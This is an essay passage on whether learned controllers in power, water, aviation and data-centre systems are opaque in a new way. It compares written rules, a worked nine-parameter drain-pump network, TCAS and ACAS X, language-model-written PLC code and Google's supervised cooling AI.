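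What followed is a better example of an interaction nobody had traced. Engineers restored the address within about two and a half hours, but by then the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost track of many of them. It tried to re-register them all at once, took so long that the registrations expired before it finished, and put them back in the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Once engineers had cleared the queue, new virtual machines started faster than the network could connect them. Automatic health checks got no answer from these machines and, as designed, took them out of service, even though the equipment was healthy. Engineers stopped the losses by switching off the automatic failover, and the last main disruption ended about 14 and a half hours after the first began.

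AWS had the source code and its own engineers to read it, so vendor secrecy and lost documentation can't explain this outage. The engineers traced the problem to DNS in 50 minutes, and AWS published the full sequence of events within about a week, whereas GE had needed eight weeks to find the fault in FirstEnergy's system. Access to the code made the interaction much quicker to explain, but nobody had used it to find the interaction before the outage.

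### Counting the combinations

Each of n functions can pair with n − 1 others, and counting this way includes every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

n(n − 1)/2

A hundred functions form 4,950 pairs. An engineer who spent an hour on each pair would need 124 working weeks. If it matters which function acts first, there are 9,900 cases, and if each case can have any of ten delays, there are 99,000. The last stage of the Southwest blackout involved at least three functions: the relay on Imperial's line, the S Line scheme and the separation scheme. A hundred functions form 161,700 groups of three, which would take about 78 years to check at an hour each.

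As with the pairs of lines in a million-line program, most of these groups don't matter. The count also leaves out speed. *Managing Abnormal Situations in the Process Industries I*, a paper on industrial plants, lists both the number of components and the speed at which interactions spread as part of what makes a system complex. When two functions affect each other over a day, somebody has time to notice, but in the Southwest, the S Line scheme stopped the generators three seconds after Imperial's line tripped.

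Perrow concluded that society should abandon, scale back or completely redesign some systems with catastrophic potential. Dulac and colleagues think this is too pessimistic, because engineers can remove connections instead of studying them all. If 100 functions are split into ten groups of ten that can't affect one another, only 450 pairs can still interact. Air traffic control works somewhat like this, with separate sectors and wide gaps between aircraft. AWS is taking a similar approach with load balancers, which spread traffic across machines. It is limiting how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks fail, which helps even if nobody predicted why they would fail.

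A power grid is harder to divide because current flows along every available path. The San Onofre scheme was designed to divide the grid in an emergency. In the inquiry's simulation without the scheme, San Diego kept its power and the lines around San Onofre had only minor overloads.

### Whether rules are to blame

The number of pairs is the same whether people wrote the functions or trained them. If an owner replaces one of 100 written controllers with a learned one, 99 pairs include the new controller and the other 4,851 are unchanged. A learned controller that stopped the Mexican generators at 269 MW would have had the same effect on San Diego as the written rule. On this view, the opacity comes from the number of functions and how tightly they are coupled, and replacing a written controller with a learned one neither creates nor removes it.

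That holds only if the new controller has the same connections as the old one. The S Line scheme responded to a single power flow. An owner might want a learned controller because it can use 50 readings at once. But each extra reading is another way for something elsewhere to affect it. A written program with 50 inputs would have the same drawback, but engineers have less reason to write one.

A better reply in defence of written rules is that engineers can simulate a written component and put bounds on what it does. The S Line scheme does nothing below 269 MW, so a tester knows to try 268 and 270. It can remove only certain generators and one line. Engineers can also simulate a learned controller and restrict what it can switch, but its parameters don't directly show where its behaviour changes, so they have to search for those points. This could be a disadvantage for the 99 pairs that include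 the new controller.

By 2011, though, the owners of the written schemes had made little use of this advantage. A simulation also needs an accurate model of everything around the rule. Some utilities modeled almost nothing beyond their own borders, and many studies left out low-voltage equipment such as Imperial's transformers. Two models of the western grid differed by a factor of two on an electrical property of the transformers that tripped first.

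When the inquiry finally simulated the San Onofre scheme, it found that if the scheme had operated by mistake on an ordinary day, with every line in service, it could have blacked out San Diego whenever the city's demand was above about 3,500 MW. In 2010, demand was above that level for 851 hours, almost a tenth of the year.

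## Whether a learned controller is opaque in a new way

An engineer who doubted the S Line scheme could find the number 269 in its settings, ask the owner why it was there, and change it without altering any other rule. A learned controller that stopped the same generators at the same flow might not contain that number anywhere. Critics conclude that learned controllers are opaque in a way that written programs never were, even old and badly documented ones. Step by step, the argument is:

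1. Every written rule had an author, who had a reason for it.
2. A learned parameter has neither an author nor a reason.
3. No part of a learned controller therefore carries a requirement that an engineer can check or repair separately.
4. Even the people who made the controller therefore can't say why it acted as it did.

### A drain pump with nine parameters

A network small enough to work out by hand makes these claims easier to judge. Suppose a waterworks wants its drain pump to run mostly while electricity is cheap, and trains a network with two inputs. One is the water level x, from 0 for an empty tank to 1 for a full one. The other is the price of power p, from 0 for the cheapest hour of the year to 1 for the most expensive. The network uses them to compute two intermediate numbers, which engineers call hidden units:

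h1 = max(0, 2x − p − 0.5)

h2 = max(0, p − 0.6)

The pump runs if:

h1 − 1.5 × h2 > 0.3

The "max" replaces any negative result with zero. When the tank is 80% full and the price is 0.4, h1 is 1.6 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.7 and h2 is 0, so the pump runs. When the tank is full and the price is at its highest, h1 is 0.5 and h2 is 0.4. The total is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so the pump stays off and the tank overflows.

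The network has nine parameters, including a weight of 0 on the level in h2 and two weights of 1 that the formulas leave out. None can be singled out as the equivalent of a wrong rule. An engineer could make the pump run in this case by changing any one of them, but each change would also affect the pump at other times. Four of the possible repairs show the problem.

| Change | New total for a full tank at the highest price | What else changes |
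|---|---|---|
| Final limit from 0.3 to −0.2 | −0.1, now above the limit | The pump also runs with an empty tank at most prices |
| Weight on h2 from 1.5 to 0.4 | 0.34 | At a price of 0.8, the pump starts at 84% instead of 95% |
| Weight on x from 2 to 2.5 | 0.4 | At a price of 0.4, the pump starts at 48% instead of 60% |
| The 0.6 in h2 to 0.9 | 0.35 | At a price of 0.8, the pump starts at 80% instead of 95% |

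The 0.3 looks most like the old limit of 80%, so an engineer might well try it first, which would run the pump dry.

The parameters have no fixed meaning either. If the engineer doubles all three numbers inside h1 and halves the weight on h1 in the final sum, four parameters have changed and the pump behaves exactly as before.

The engineer can nevertheless rewrite the network as ordinary rules. Up to a price of 0.6, h2 is zero, so the pump runs when 2x − p − 0.5 is above 0.3. At higher prices, the engineer also subtracts 1.5 × (p − 0.6). Solving for x gives:

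If p ≤ 0.6: RUN = x > 0.4 + 0.5p

If p > 0.6: RUN = x > 1.25p − 0.05

The rewritten version makes the fault easy to see. The tank level at which the pump starts rises from 40% at the lowest price to 70% at a price of 0.6 and 100% at 0.84, so at 0.84 and above the pump can't start at all. The fault is also easy to repair, because adding "or x > 0.95" to both lines makes a full tank drain whatever the price and affects only tanks that are nearly full. The nine parameters had no place for that requirement.

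So a tiny network isn't opaque to an engineer who has its parameters and an hour to study them. But the algebra doesn't explain why the starting level climbs so steeply above 0.6. Perhaps the simulated plant never had a full tank at the highest price, or perhaps the reward penalized overflow too lightly. Either could have produced these nine numbers, and each would need a different repair.

### Rules whose reasons are gone

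People did write nearly all the rules in older controllers, but not always for a reason. The drain pump's original limit of 80% could be a supplier's default that nobody thought about. And even if there was a reason thirty years ago, it doesn't help an engineer who can't find it, as with the dead condition that may have belonged to a contractor or to a river gauge.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, raised this problem long before neural networks were in common use. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he described large programs that many people had written and patched over the years. He argued that by the time such a program was in service, most of its programmers had moved on and nobody understood it any more, even though every line had a human author.

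A defender of the argument can answer that a lost reason is different from one that never existed. An engineer can sometimes recover a lost reason by tracing a wire or telephoning a retired electrician. No person chose the learned controller's 1.5, so the engineer has no one to ask about it.

The difference is clearest when a written program and a network do the same job. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, start from the proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1977 the mathematicians Appel and Haken reduced the problem to 1,834 cases, and their program took more than a month on a supercomputer to check them. The proof is too long for any person to check, but Appel and Haken knew how the program tested each case because it did what they would have done by hand.

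Duede and Davey then imagine a network that has learned from examples and has never misjudged one. It approves all 1,834 cases in about a minute. An observer might be able to tell which case it was working on, but not how it was judging that case. The written program, by contrast, was not opaque to anyone who had worked on it, even though its calculation was long.

This is a good argument that authorship can matter, but its example is the best case for a written program. Appel and Haken's program had one task and an exact statement of what to check, and its authors were there to explain it. A waterworks that has lost its project file has none of these advantages. Its engineers can still follow any single rung, which the observer of the network can't do, but they may be no better at saying what the rung is for.

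### Where a parameter comes from

A learned parameter has a history even if no person chose its value. People chose the drain-pump network's inputs, its reward and the weather in its simulation, and the training program then set the parameters. It settled on 1.5 only because that value scored well in combination with the other eight numbers.

Philosophers disagree about how much this history explains. Duede and Davey call the training procedure transparent; students in a first machine learning course often write their own version of it. Søgaard uses the term "training-opacity" for cases where experts who inspect a network can't say how its parameters came from its training data. On his view, even a network with two parameters can be opaque in this way, because the result may depend on the order of the examples, and training programs usually shuffle them without recording that order.

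Both claims can be right because one is about the training procedure and the other is about a particular result. An engineer can know exactly how the training program adjusts parameters without knowing why one of them ended at 1.5 rather than 0.4.

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, go further and argue that even complete records would not remove the difficulty. They treat training as a complex system, like the weather or an animal population, and point to three properties that make it hard to understand:

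- The outcome depends on how the designers set the starting parameters. In one published comparison, networks that differed only in this respect had error rates up to 12% apart. In another, one network learned its task and the other never did.
- Each adjustment depends on all the parameters at once, and then changes the conditions for the next adjustment. As a result, researchers have no usable formula for how a realistic network will develop, and have to experiment.
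- The outcome depends on the training examples and their order. In an experiment by Koh and Liang, a change too small to see in one training image reversed the network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

Most of this evidence comes from image recognition, and the networks that run pumps are usually far smaller. Stein and Raidl also concede that what counts as a "small" change in the starting parameters is debatable.

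Nor is such sensitivity peculiar to learning. One of their own illustrations is a formula that biologists use for the size of a population from one generation to the next:

next = 4 × current × (1 − current)

Starting from 0.51, the rule's tenth result is about 0.530, and starting from 0.52, it is about 0.996. Anybody could program this rule into a PLC, but even a person who understood every symbol would have to run it to know what it would produce.

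Stein and Raidl are describing the training, not the finished network. The finished network's parameters no longer change, so they are not claiming that learned controllers act erratically. Training opacity therefore matters most to an engineer who wants to retrain the controller, and very little to an operator monitoring it.

Training can also leave better records than old automation did. A supplier who keeps the data, the software and the random starting values can repeat the training and watch any parameter change, although differences in how computers round numbers may alter the results slightly. An electrician's change to a circuit, such as an added contact, can't be replayed in this way. With the training records, the engineer could find out whether the simulated tank was ever full at the highest price.

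Stein and Raidl would reply that an engineer can watch a controller without understanding it. One of their standards for understanding is whether the engineer can roughly predict what a change to the training will do without running it. If the engineer multiplies the penalty for overflow by ten, the pump would probably start to drain full tanks whatever the electricity price, but it might also run at expensive hours with the tank half empty. The engineer has to train the network to find out. With the original rule, anyone can tell what changing 80% to 70% will do, at least until other rules depend on it.

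### What it has learned

How a controller learned is a separate question from what it learned. The algebra on the drain pump showed exactly how the starting level depends on the price without showing anything about the training. Boge draws this distinction for neural networks generally and argues that the two kinds of opacity are independent, because researchers can investigate either one while ignoring the other.

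Boge considers the opacity of what a network has learned to be new. People who write a simulation build their ideas about its subject into the program. Training a network starts with data, and any connection to ideas about the world has to come afterwards, so the network may learn a pattern its users have no concept for. He worries mainly that scientists will make discoveries they can't explain.

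The worry applies to infrastructure in a modest form. Even an undocumented rule began as somebody's idea about the plant, but a learned controller with 50 readings might start a pump early because some combination of pressures, flows and temperatures tends to precede a surge of drainage water. If no engineer has noticed the combination, nobody could have written a requirement about it, and nobody would know when it stopped being a reliable sign.

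Boge took a milder view in an earlier paper with Grünke, *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, which compares neural networks with the simulations that physicists use at CERN's ATLAS experiment. The simulations are opaque mainly because they are so complex, with many contributors and often sloppy documentation. Networks have an additional source of opacity because the training program does the tuning that scientists would otherwise do themselves. It may go through the data tens of thousands of times, and the finished parameters don't show the steps.

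Even so, Boge and Grünke call both kinds of opacity contingent, because a being with enough calculating power, like the demon Laplace imagined, could follow every step of either. They also hold that every kind of opacity they identify is continuous with opacity in science done without computers. On that view, a learned controller could have a new source of opacity without creating a wholly new problem for people, which seems about right for the drain pump.

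### Whether written parts can be repaired separately

Some written programs also have parts that can't be repaired separately, so finding this defect in a network does little to show that learned controllers are opaque in a new way. Lenhard and Winsberg argued in 2010 that climate models have become so entangled that nobody can trace a bad result to one component. Modellers tune each part to work with the others, so a kludge in one place may compensate for an error elsewhere. Replacing one part with a more accurate one can then make the whole model worse.

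Control systems can behave in the same way. Imperial raised the risk of another cascade when it corrected the wrong setting on its transformer relay. Both rules for the pumps that shared a generator were sensible, and the fault lay in their combination, much as it does with the nine parameters.

But written systems don't have to become this entangled. The simulation code specific to the ATLAS experiment has about 250,000 lines, plus about 70,000 lines of comments, yet Boge and Grünke think the physicists there understand their simulations fairly well. They can because the program has parts with separate jobs. Each part comes from a physical model that somebody understood before programming it, and automatic tests check the parts both separately and together.

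An engineer can also search a written program, even one of a million lines, for just the code that can switch on pump 4. The same search of a fully connected network with one output would return almost every parameter. This seems to be the strongest point for the argument, because it holds even when the names in the written program are gone and its authors are no longer available.

### A million parameters

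Søgaard argues that size is enough to make a network "inference-opaque", meaning that experts who inspect it can't say why, in general, a given input leads to a given output. He starts with a model that people can understand, such as a short list of nested if-statements, and adds one suspected source of opacity at a time. Adding a few hidden units or a nonlinearity leaves the model understandable, but no one could understand a million if-statements. He therefore denies that neural networks are opaque in any unique way, and suggests that no small model is inference-opaque.

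The drain-pump network fits his account well. It has hidden units and bends, and an hour of algebra was enough to understand it. With about a million parameters, the same design would have 250,000 hidden units. On a chart of level against price, each unit switches between zero and a positive value along a straight line. These lines could divide the chart into up to 31 billion pieces, each with its own version of the rule. One engineer working full time would need more than 40,000 years to read them all at ten seconds each. Many neighbouring pieces would probably have almost identical rules, but the engineer would have to confirm that.

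Nobody would need to read them, because with two inputs the engineer can run the network at every whole percentage of level and price (101 × 101 = 10,201 combinations) and chart the results. The chart would show at a glance that the pump never runs at the highest prices. If the sensors report only whole percentages, the chart covers every possible input.

So when a controller has few inputs, its number of parameters matters less than it seems to. With 50 inputs that can each take ten values, a learned controller and a written program both have 10^50 possible input combinations, too many for any chart or test to cover. But each rule in a written program usually mentions only a few inputs, so an engineer studying that rule can ignore the rest. In a fully connected network, every input feeds every unit in the first layer. One physics network that Boge and Grünke discuss has five hidden layers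 of 300 units each, with more than two trillion routes through them.

Søgaard is probably right that size makes a finished network hard to read. But his if-statements are a poor comparison for a control program that engineers have divided into routines for separate pumps and valves. Even at the same size, a program and a network can differ greatly in how much an engineer has to read to answer one question.

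### Whether the makers can say why

Parts of a large network may mean something even though no single parameter does. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic looked for patterns of activity inside a language model that represented recognisable ideas. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found a pattern associated with Texas. Replacing it with the pattern for California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. This experiment tested one part of the network on its own, which the argument rules out.

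This is a partial answer, since the researchers got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. People also added the label "Texas" after training. The label may correctly describe what the pattern does, but nobody put the pattern there to meet a requirement. An engineer who labels an uncommented program also does so afterwards, but has the advantage of being able to look for what the programmer intended.

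Makers can often answer the narrower question of which inputs mattered. The mathematicians in Duede's knot example measured how strongly each geometric property affected their network's predictions and found that three had the strongest effects. Similarly, the maker of the drain-pump network could report that the price had kept the pump off, because the pump would have run at the same water level if the price had been lower.

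Whether that answer is good enough depends on how people use the network. Duede argues that opacity does little harm while a network only suggests ideas, and becomes a problem when people treat its output as a finding or as the basis of a high-stakes decision. If the waterworks used the network to look for a better limit, and an engineer then checked the limit and typed it into the old rule, the engineer could justify the limit without having to justify the network. When the network switches the pump itself, nobody checks its output before it can cause an overflow.

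A fault is much easier to investigate in a learned controller with fixed parameters and no stored state, because the engineer can replay the level and price from the log. By contrast, GE needed eight weeks to find the timing error in FirstEnergy's alarm software.

It is hard to know when the investigation of a learned controller is over. Two processes writing to the same data at once is an error whatever the software is for, so GE's staff knew when they had found their fault. Replaying the drain pump's worst hour shows that −0.1 is less than 0.3, which is correct arithmetic and a fault only because tanks must not overflow. Unless someone has written that requirement in a specification (a statement, separate from the controller, of what it must do), the engineer will find no hint of it in the parameters. A written rule containing "or x > 0.95" would be a strong hint even without a comment.

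### New to engineers, new to operators

The argument is mostly about what engineers lose, since few operators have ever seen the program that runs their plant. To judge whether the opacity is new, it helps to compare a well-kept written program with a large learned controller, and to ask which questions engineers and operators could each answer before the learned controller was introduced.

| Question | What changes for the operator | What changes for the engineer |
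|---|---|---|
| Is it working? | Very little, since a stuck sensor looks the same | There may be no rule that implies what "working" means |
| What is it doing? | Nothing | Nothing |
| Why is it doing that? | Very little, if they never saw the program | They can replay the case but may find no rule to point to |
| What will it do next? | There may be no single limit to remember | They can compute any one case but can't list them all |
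| Could anyone find out? | The person they telephone may not know either | The supplier may not know either |

The last row is the one that Müller has in mind when he contrasts shallow opacity with what he calls standard opacity, which remains for experts even after research. FirstEnergy's alarm software was not opaque in this sense, since research did find the fault. A large learned controller could be, although better methods of interpretation might change that. (Müller's most alarming term, "deep opacity", has nothing to do with controllers. It refers to the impossibility of knowing what future analysis might reveal in a set of data.)

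While the tank is filling, an expert who can't explain the controller is no more help to an operator than one who can't be reached. The two cases differ the next morning, when the second expert can be reached and can explain the controller. When AEMO asked about the South Australian wind farms, for example, the answer fitted in a small table. The supplier of a large neural network might only be able to list the cases in which the pump had failed to start.

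Repairs could affect operators more than the original opacity does. When an engineer changes a written limit from 80% to 70%, operators can learn all they need from a one-line note in the shift log. Retraining may move the pump's starting level a little at every price, as the change from 2 to 2.5 did in the small network, and the supplier may be unable to describe the difference briefly. An operator who had learned by watching that the pump usually started at about 60% on a cheap night would have to learn the new level, and might first notice the change when the pump did something unexpected.

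## Systems that mix written rules with learned behaviour

Many real controllers fall between the drain pump's one-line rule and its nine-parameter network. People may write a formula and let a computer fit the numbers, or write the goals and let a computer work out the rules. These mixtures test the argument that learned controllers are opaque in a new way because nobody chose each parameter for a reason and nobody can repair one parameter on its own.

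### Feedback controllers that tune themselves

A drain pump with a variable-speed motor can hold the tank at a steady level instead of switching on and off. The usual controller for this kind of job follows a formula such as:

SPEED = 50 + K × (ERROR + SUM / T)

ERROR is the number of percentage points by which the level exceeds its target. SUM adds up the error once a second, so it grows while the level stays too high. K and T are settings, and many controllers can find them automatically. The tuning program switches the pump between, say, 30% and 70% speed each time the level crosses the target, and measures how the level swings. Suppose it swings 2 points either way every 120 seconds. The program estimates the value of K at which the level would keep swinging by itself:

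4 × 20 / (π × 2) = 12.7

The 20 is half the difference between the two speeds. A rule of thumb that the engineers John Ziegler and Nathaniel Nichols published in 1942 sets K at 45% of this value and T at the period divided by 1.2. That gives K = 5.7 and T = 100 seconds.

Nobody chose 5.7, but its meaning is clear. For each point of excess level, the pump speeds up by 5.7 points at once, and by another 5.7 if the excess lasts 100 seconds. An engineer can change the number without changing anything else, and can see that doubling it would bring it close to 12.7. The number is based on how the tank responded on the day of the test, so it may no longer be justified if a site replaces the pump without repeating the test.

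The part of the formula most opaque to an operator is SUM, which people wrote. It is a stored value that the level gauge doesn't show, like the bit in the original rule. When the level is exactly on target, ERROR is 0, but the pump may be running at 50% if SUM is 0 or at 70% if SUM is about 350.

### Collision avoidance by rules

Large airliners must carry TCAS II (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which warns pilots of an imminent collision and tells them to climb or descend. Its rules come from people. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, give the main steps:

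1. Extend both flight paths in a straight line. If the time to the closest approach and the distance between the aircraft at that point are both small, issue an alert.
2. Project a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot responds after five seconds, and choose the direction that leaves more separation.
3. Choose the gentlest rate in that direction that leaves enough separation.

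A pilot could learn this in a few minutes. The complexity comes from many other rules, which cover noisy sensors, slow responses, encounters with several aircraft at once, and when to strengthen or reverse an advisory.

In 2002, TCAS issued advisories for one aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, to climb and another to descend. The first crew instead followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, and the aircraft collided. Reversing the second aircraft's advisory would have prevented the collision, but the rules did not allow it. Engineers proposed a change to the reversal rules in 2004, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018), and it became part of Version 7.1. Some pilots had also responded in the wrong direction to an advisory to adjust their vertical speed, so Version 7.1 changed that advisory to "Level off", according to the FAA's booklet on the new version.

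*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that version 7.1 of TCAS took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it contained only a few changes. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that changing one rule or setting can affect both collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict. Some of these researchers helped to develop the replacement for TCAS, so they have reason to emphasise the older system's faults. Still, six years is a long time for a small revision, and it suggests that being able to edit a rule separately is of limited use when engineers have to recheck everything else.

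### Collision avoidance by table

The replacement, ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), uses a table that a computer calculates in advance. Its developers specify which outcomes to avoid and how heavily to penalise each one. They also write a model of how aircraft move, including random manoeuvres by the other aircraft and delays in the pilot's response.

With invented numbers, suppose a near collision costs 1,000 and an advisory costs 10. In one situation, staying silent leads to a near collision 5% of the time, and telling the pilot to climb leads to one 1% of the time. The expected costs are:

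Silent: 0.05 × 1,000 = 50

Climb: 10 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 20

The table stores both costs, and the aircraft's computer will choose the climb because its cost, 20, is lower. In a method called dynamic programming, the program uses 20 as the cost of getting into that situation when it works out the situations one step earlier, and continues backwards from the moment of collision until it has filled the table. If the developers raised the cost of an advisory to 45, climbing would cost 55 and the system would issue no advisory.

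The real table for vertical advisories uses five quantities to describe a situation: the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. Kochenderfer and colleagues put the number of situations at up to 10 million. An ordinary desktop computer in 2012 needed about ten minutes to compute the table, which took up 300 megabytes.

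*ACAS X*, a page from the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, calls the system machine learning, though the system's developers usually describe it as optimisation. It counts as a learned controller either way, because no person chose any entry in its table. However, an engineer can check the reason for each entry by repeating the arithmetic, and no one can do that for the 1.5 in the drain-pump network.

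| What an engineer wants to know | TCAS II | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Why is this rule or entry here? | Consult its author or the design records | Recompute it from the costs and the model |
| Why did it give this advisory? | Trace the rules | Compare the stored costs |
| How do I change what it does? | Edit a rule | Change a cost or the model and compute a new table |
| What else will the change affect? | Simulate many encounters | Simulate many encounters |

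The developers used the third row repeatedly. Holland and colleagues describe nine versions of the table in 15 months. The first three gave fewer alerts than TCAS but more of the disruptive kind that make a pilot climb or descend. The team raised the penalty for alerts and added one that grew with the difference between the advised vertical speed and the current one. By the ninth version, disruptive alerts were 28% below those of TCAS. In simulation, near collisions were 1.48% as frequent as without any system, compared with 3.60% for TCAS. These results come from the laboratory that designed the table, but they show that a requirement can have a definite place in such a system, in the penalties instead of the table's entries.

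The developers could also explain behaviour they had not expected. Plots of a simplified version showed that it delayed an alert when two aircraft were at nearly the same altitude, which surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. It waited because a short delay may show which aircraft will end up higher, whereas an early advisory might have to be reversed. An early version also gave 38% more advisories than TCAS during approaches to parallel runways, because its model did not include those approaches.

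Nobody can check the whole ACAS X table by reading it. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) count more than 29 million regions between its stored points, which lead to at least half a trillion cases. They prove mathematically which advisories are safe if the pilot follows them and the other aircraft stays within set limits on its manoeuvres. Engineers can then test the table's advisories against those conditions.

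Researchers have also trained neural networks to imitate such tables using less memory. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) studies two prototypes and warns that a wrong advisory could send a pilot towards the other aircraft. The network's parameters lack the table's simple derivation, but engineers can compare the network's outputs with the table at every stored point. A waterworks that trained a network directly would have no table for this comparison.

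Pilots should notice little difference between TCAS and ACAS X. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) says that the two systems have identical inputs and outputs, although their developers derived the logic in completely different ways. ACAS X may even be easier to follow. Kochenderfer and colleagues describe a simulated encounter in which TCAS told the pilot to descend, two seconds later to climb, and then to level off. In the same encounter, ACAS X gave one advisory, "Do not descend".

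Neither design guarantees that the crew will know whether the equipment is working. In 2006 two aircraft collided over Brazil after the crew of one failed to recognise that their transponder and TCAS were not operating. In *Collision Avoidance Systems*, a 2023 presentation for the FAA, Maggard says that some applicants for approval still wrongly rate an unannounced loss of TCAS as minor or as having no effect on safety.

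### Control code that a language model wrote

A language model can write a PLC program that an engineer can read line by line, although no person decided what each line should be. Suppose an engineer asks for a program that starts the drain pump above 80%, stops it below 30%, and never runs it while the motor is tripped. The original rule meets this request, and so does:

WANT = (HIGH or WANT) and not LOW

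RUN = WANT and not TRIP

If the motor trips while the tank is draining, the original program waits after the reset until the water is high again before restarting the pump, but the new program restarts it at once, perhaps while an electrician is still beside it. The request didn't cover this case, so both programs satisfy it.

A human programmer might have chosen one version deliberately, or might never have considered the question. A model wrote this program, so engineers have no programmer to ask. They can prompt the model for a reason, but its answer may be unrelated to how it produced the line. The claim that every written rule had an author with a reason is therefore false for this program.

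The engineer can still work out exactly why the pump started, and can fix the restart by editing the first line to read "and not LOW and not TRIP". Rules that no person wrote can therefore be easy to repair. The nine-parameter network was hard to repair because each number affected the pump at many levels and prices, which would have been just as true if a person had picked all nine.

The tests determine whether anyone notices the restart. *SemaPLC* (2026) evaluates a system that writes PLC code and checks it while writing it. A separate judge derives properties from the written request, compiles each program and checks whether it satisfies them. A program passes if it satisfies at least 80% of the properties, and an inconclusive check counts as a failure. That is a reasonable standard for comparing systems, but a program with five properties could violate one and still pass, even if that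 one were "never run while tripped". In other tasks, the system adds code to an existing project, and part of the score comes from checking the program's text without running it. This method could easily miss a fault like the one in the stairwell-light program.

*PLCWorld* (2026) runs the code in simulated plants, so a program's outputs affect its next readings. The tasks include motion control and material handling at three levels of difficulty. Six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, each write three programs per task without tools, feedback or a chance to revise. The study also compares GPT-5.5 alone with four systems that add their own verification to the same model. Each program runs under every condition listed for its task, at a realistic scan period. Even this test would reveal the drain pump's restart only if one of those conditions included a trip and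 a reset. Chang and Khan found that a program's score can fall sharply when testers add rare events.

Still, model-written code could be better documented than much of the code now in service if the site keeps the request, the tests and the reviewer's comments. Its staff will then know what the program was supposed to do, which Bozzelli's customer did not. The logic will be undocumented from the first day if the site copies the code into the PLC and deletes the request.

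### A learned supervisor in Google's data centres

Engineers can also leave the old rules in place and put a learned controller above them. Google and its AI company DeepMind began in 2016 with a system that recommended cooling settings to data-centre operators, who decided whether to apply them. The operators said that this took too much effort. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe the next version, which applied the settings itself:

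1. Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors and sent them to neural networks in the cloud.
2. The networks predicted the energy use and temperatures that different combinations of settings would produce.
3. The system discarded options in which it had low confidence or that broke a list of limits set by the operators, and chose the remaining option with the lowest energy use.
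4. The data centre's local control system checked the chosen settings against its own limits before applying them.

If the learned system broke a safety limit, control passed automatically to a neutral state. Operators could also switch the learned system off at any time, which returned the cooling to the site's written rules. The software made the transfer gradually to avoid sudden changes in the equipment.

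Google deliberately kept the settings within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings. By the company's figures, savings rose from 12% to about 30% in nine months. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports savings of about 40% for the earlier recommendations.

The networks themselves fit the argument for a new kind of opacity fairly well, since no single parameter represented a temperature limit. But the complete system had temperature limits that engineers could read and change separately. Google could also partly explain any action, because the system chose the allowed option with the lowest predicted energy use. Explaining the prediction would have been harder, but operators could make sense of some choices afterwards. One was surprised that the system produced colder water than usual in winter, but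 understood that this reduced the energy needed for cooling.

### Learned controllers in service in 2025 and 2026

There seems to be no public register of learned controllers in power, water or transport. Company announcements are a poor substitute because they rarely cover systems that a site has switched off. The canal and pumped-storage controllers that researchers published in 2026 were trained in simulation, so their publication does not show that any utility lets them control equipment.

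ACAS X has a clearer public record. In September 2023, according to Maggard, nobody had applied for US approval of equipment using ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, and European rules did not yet allow it. US and European regulators have since acted to permit ACAS X, according to FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance*, written a year after an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025.

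ACAS X is permitted but not yet widely used. AIN (2026) lists safety recommendations that would require it on new aircraft that must now carry TCAS, and would require existing ones to be retrofitted. The Air Current reports that the FAA has not committed to this and that widespread use could be years away. The bill summarised in the House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section by Section* would have a committee develop recommendations for a requirement.

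The systems also differ in how much authority they have. Google's system changed equipment directly, but only within limits, and operators could overrule it. ACAS X gives instructions to a pilot, but pilots' procedures give these instructions priority over those of air traffic control, and a pilot has only seconds to question them.

### What the written layer can and cannot do

Suppose a learned supervisor sets the tank level at which a drain pump starts, and updates it every hour. The PLC accepts only settings between 60% and 85%, and always starts the pump if the level reaches 90%. An operator who knows these limits can predict that the pump will start between 60% and 90%, and that the tank won't overflow if the sensor and pump work, but still can't say why the supervisor chose 83% tonight. The PLC's written rules mainly limit harm, but they also make the pump somewhat more predictable.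 Narrowing the allowed range to 75–80% would make it more predictable still, but would leave the supervisor less room to save electricity.

Limits on individual pumps may not be enough for a whole site. If 20 pumps share a power supply that can start only five at once, the supervisor could choose an acceptable level for every pump and still start all 20 together. To prevent this, someone has to think to limit how many pumps can start at the same time.

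The written rules can also decide the outcome, however good the learned part is. Both TCAS and ACAS Xa suppress climb and descend advisories near the ground. Neal Suchy, who manages the FAA's collision avoidance programme, told a hearing on the Washington collision that neither system would have issued such an advisory, according to FlightGlobal. To change that, engineers would have had to lower the altitude limit, not improve the table. The recommendations reported by AIN include studying whether they can lower it.

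Katz and colleagues record that engineers raised that limit because of a trial of TCAS in normal airline service, and this history helps with such a study. An engineer who finds an unexplained limit in an old PLC has no record like this and can't tell whether widening it would be harmless.

An undocumented written layer causes other problems too. If the drain pump still has the dead condition "and not B3/21", and someone reconnects the wire to a river gauge, the PLC may not start the pump during a flood. The supervisor's supplier will see a correct command and the operator will see an idle pump, but neither will know about the gauge.

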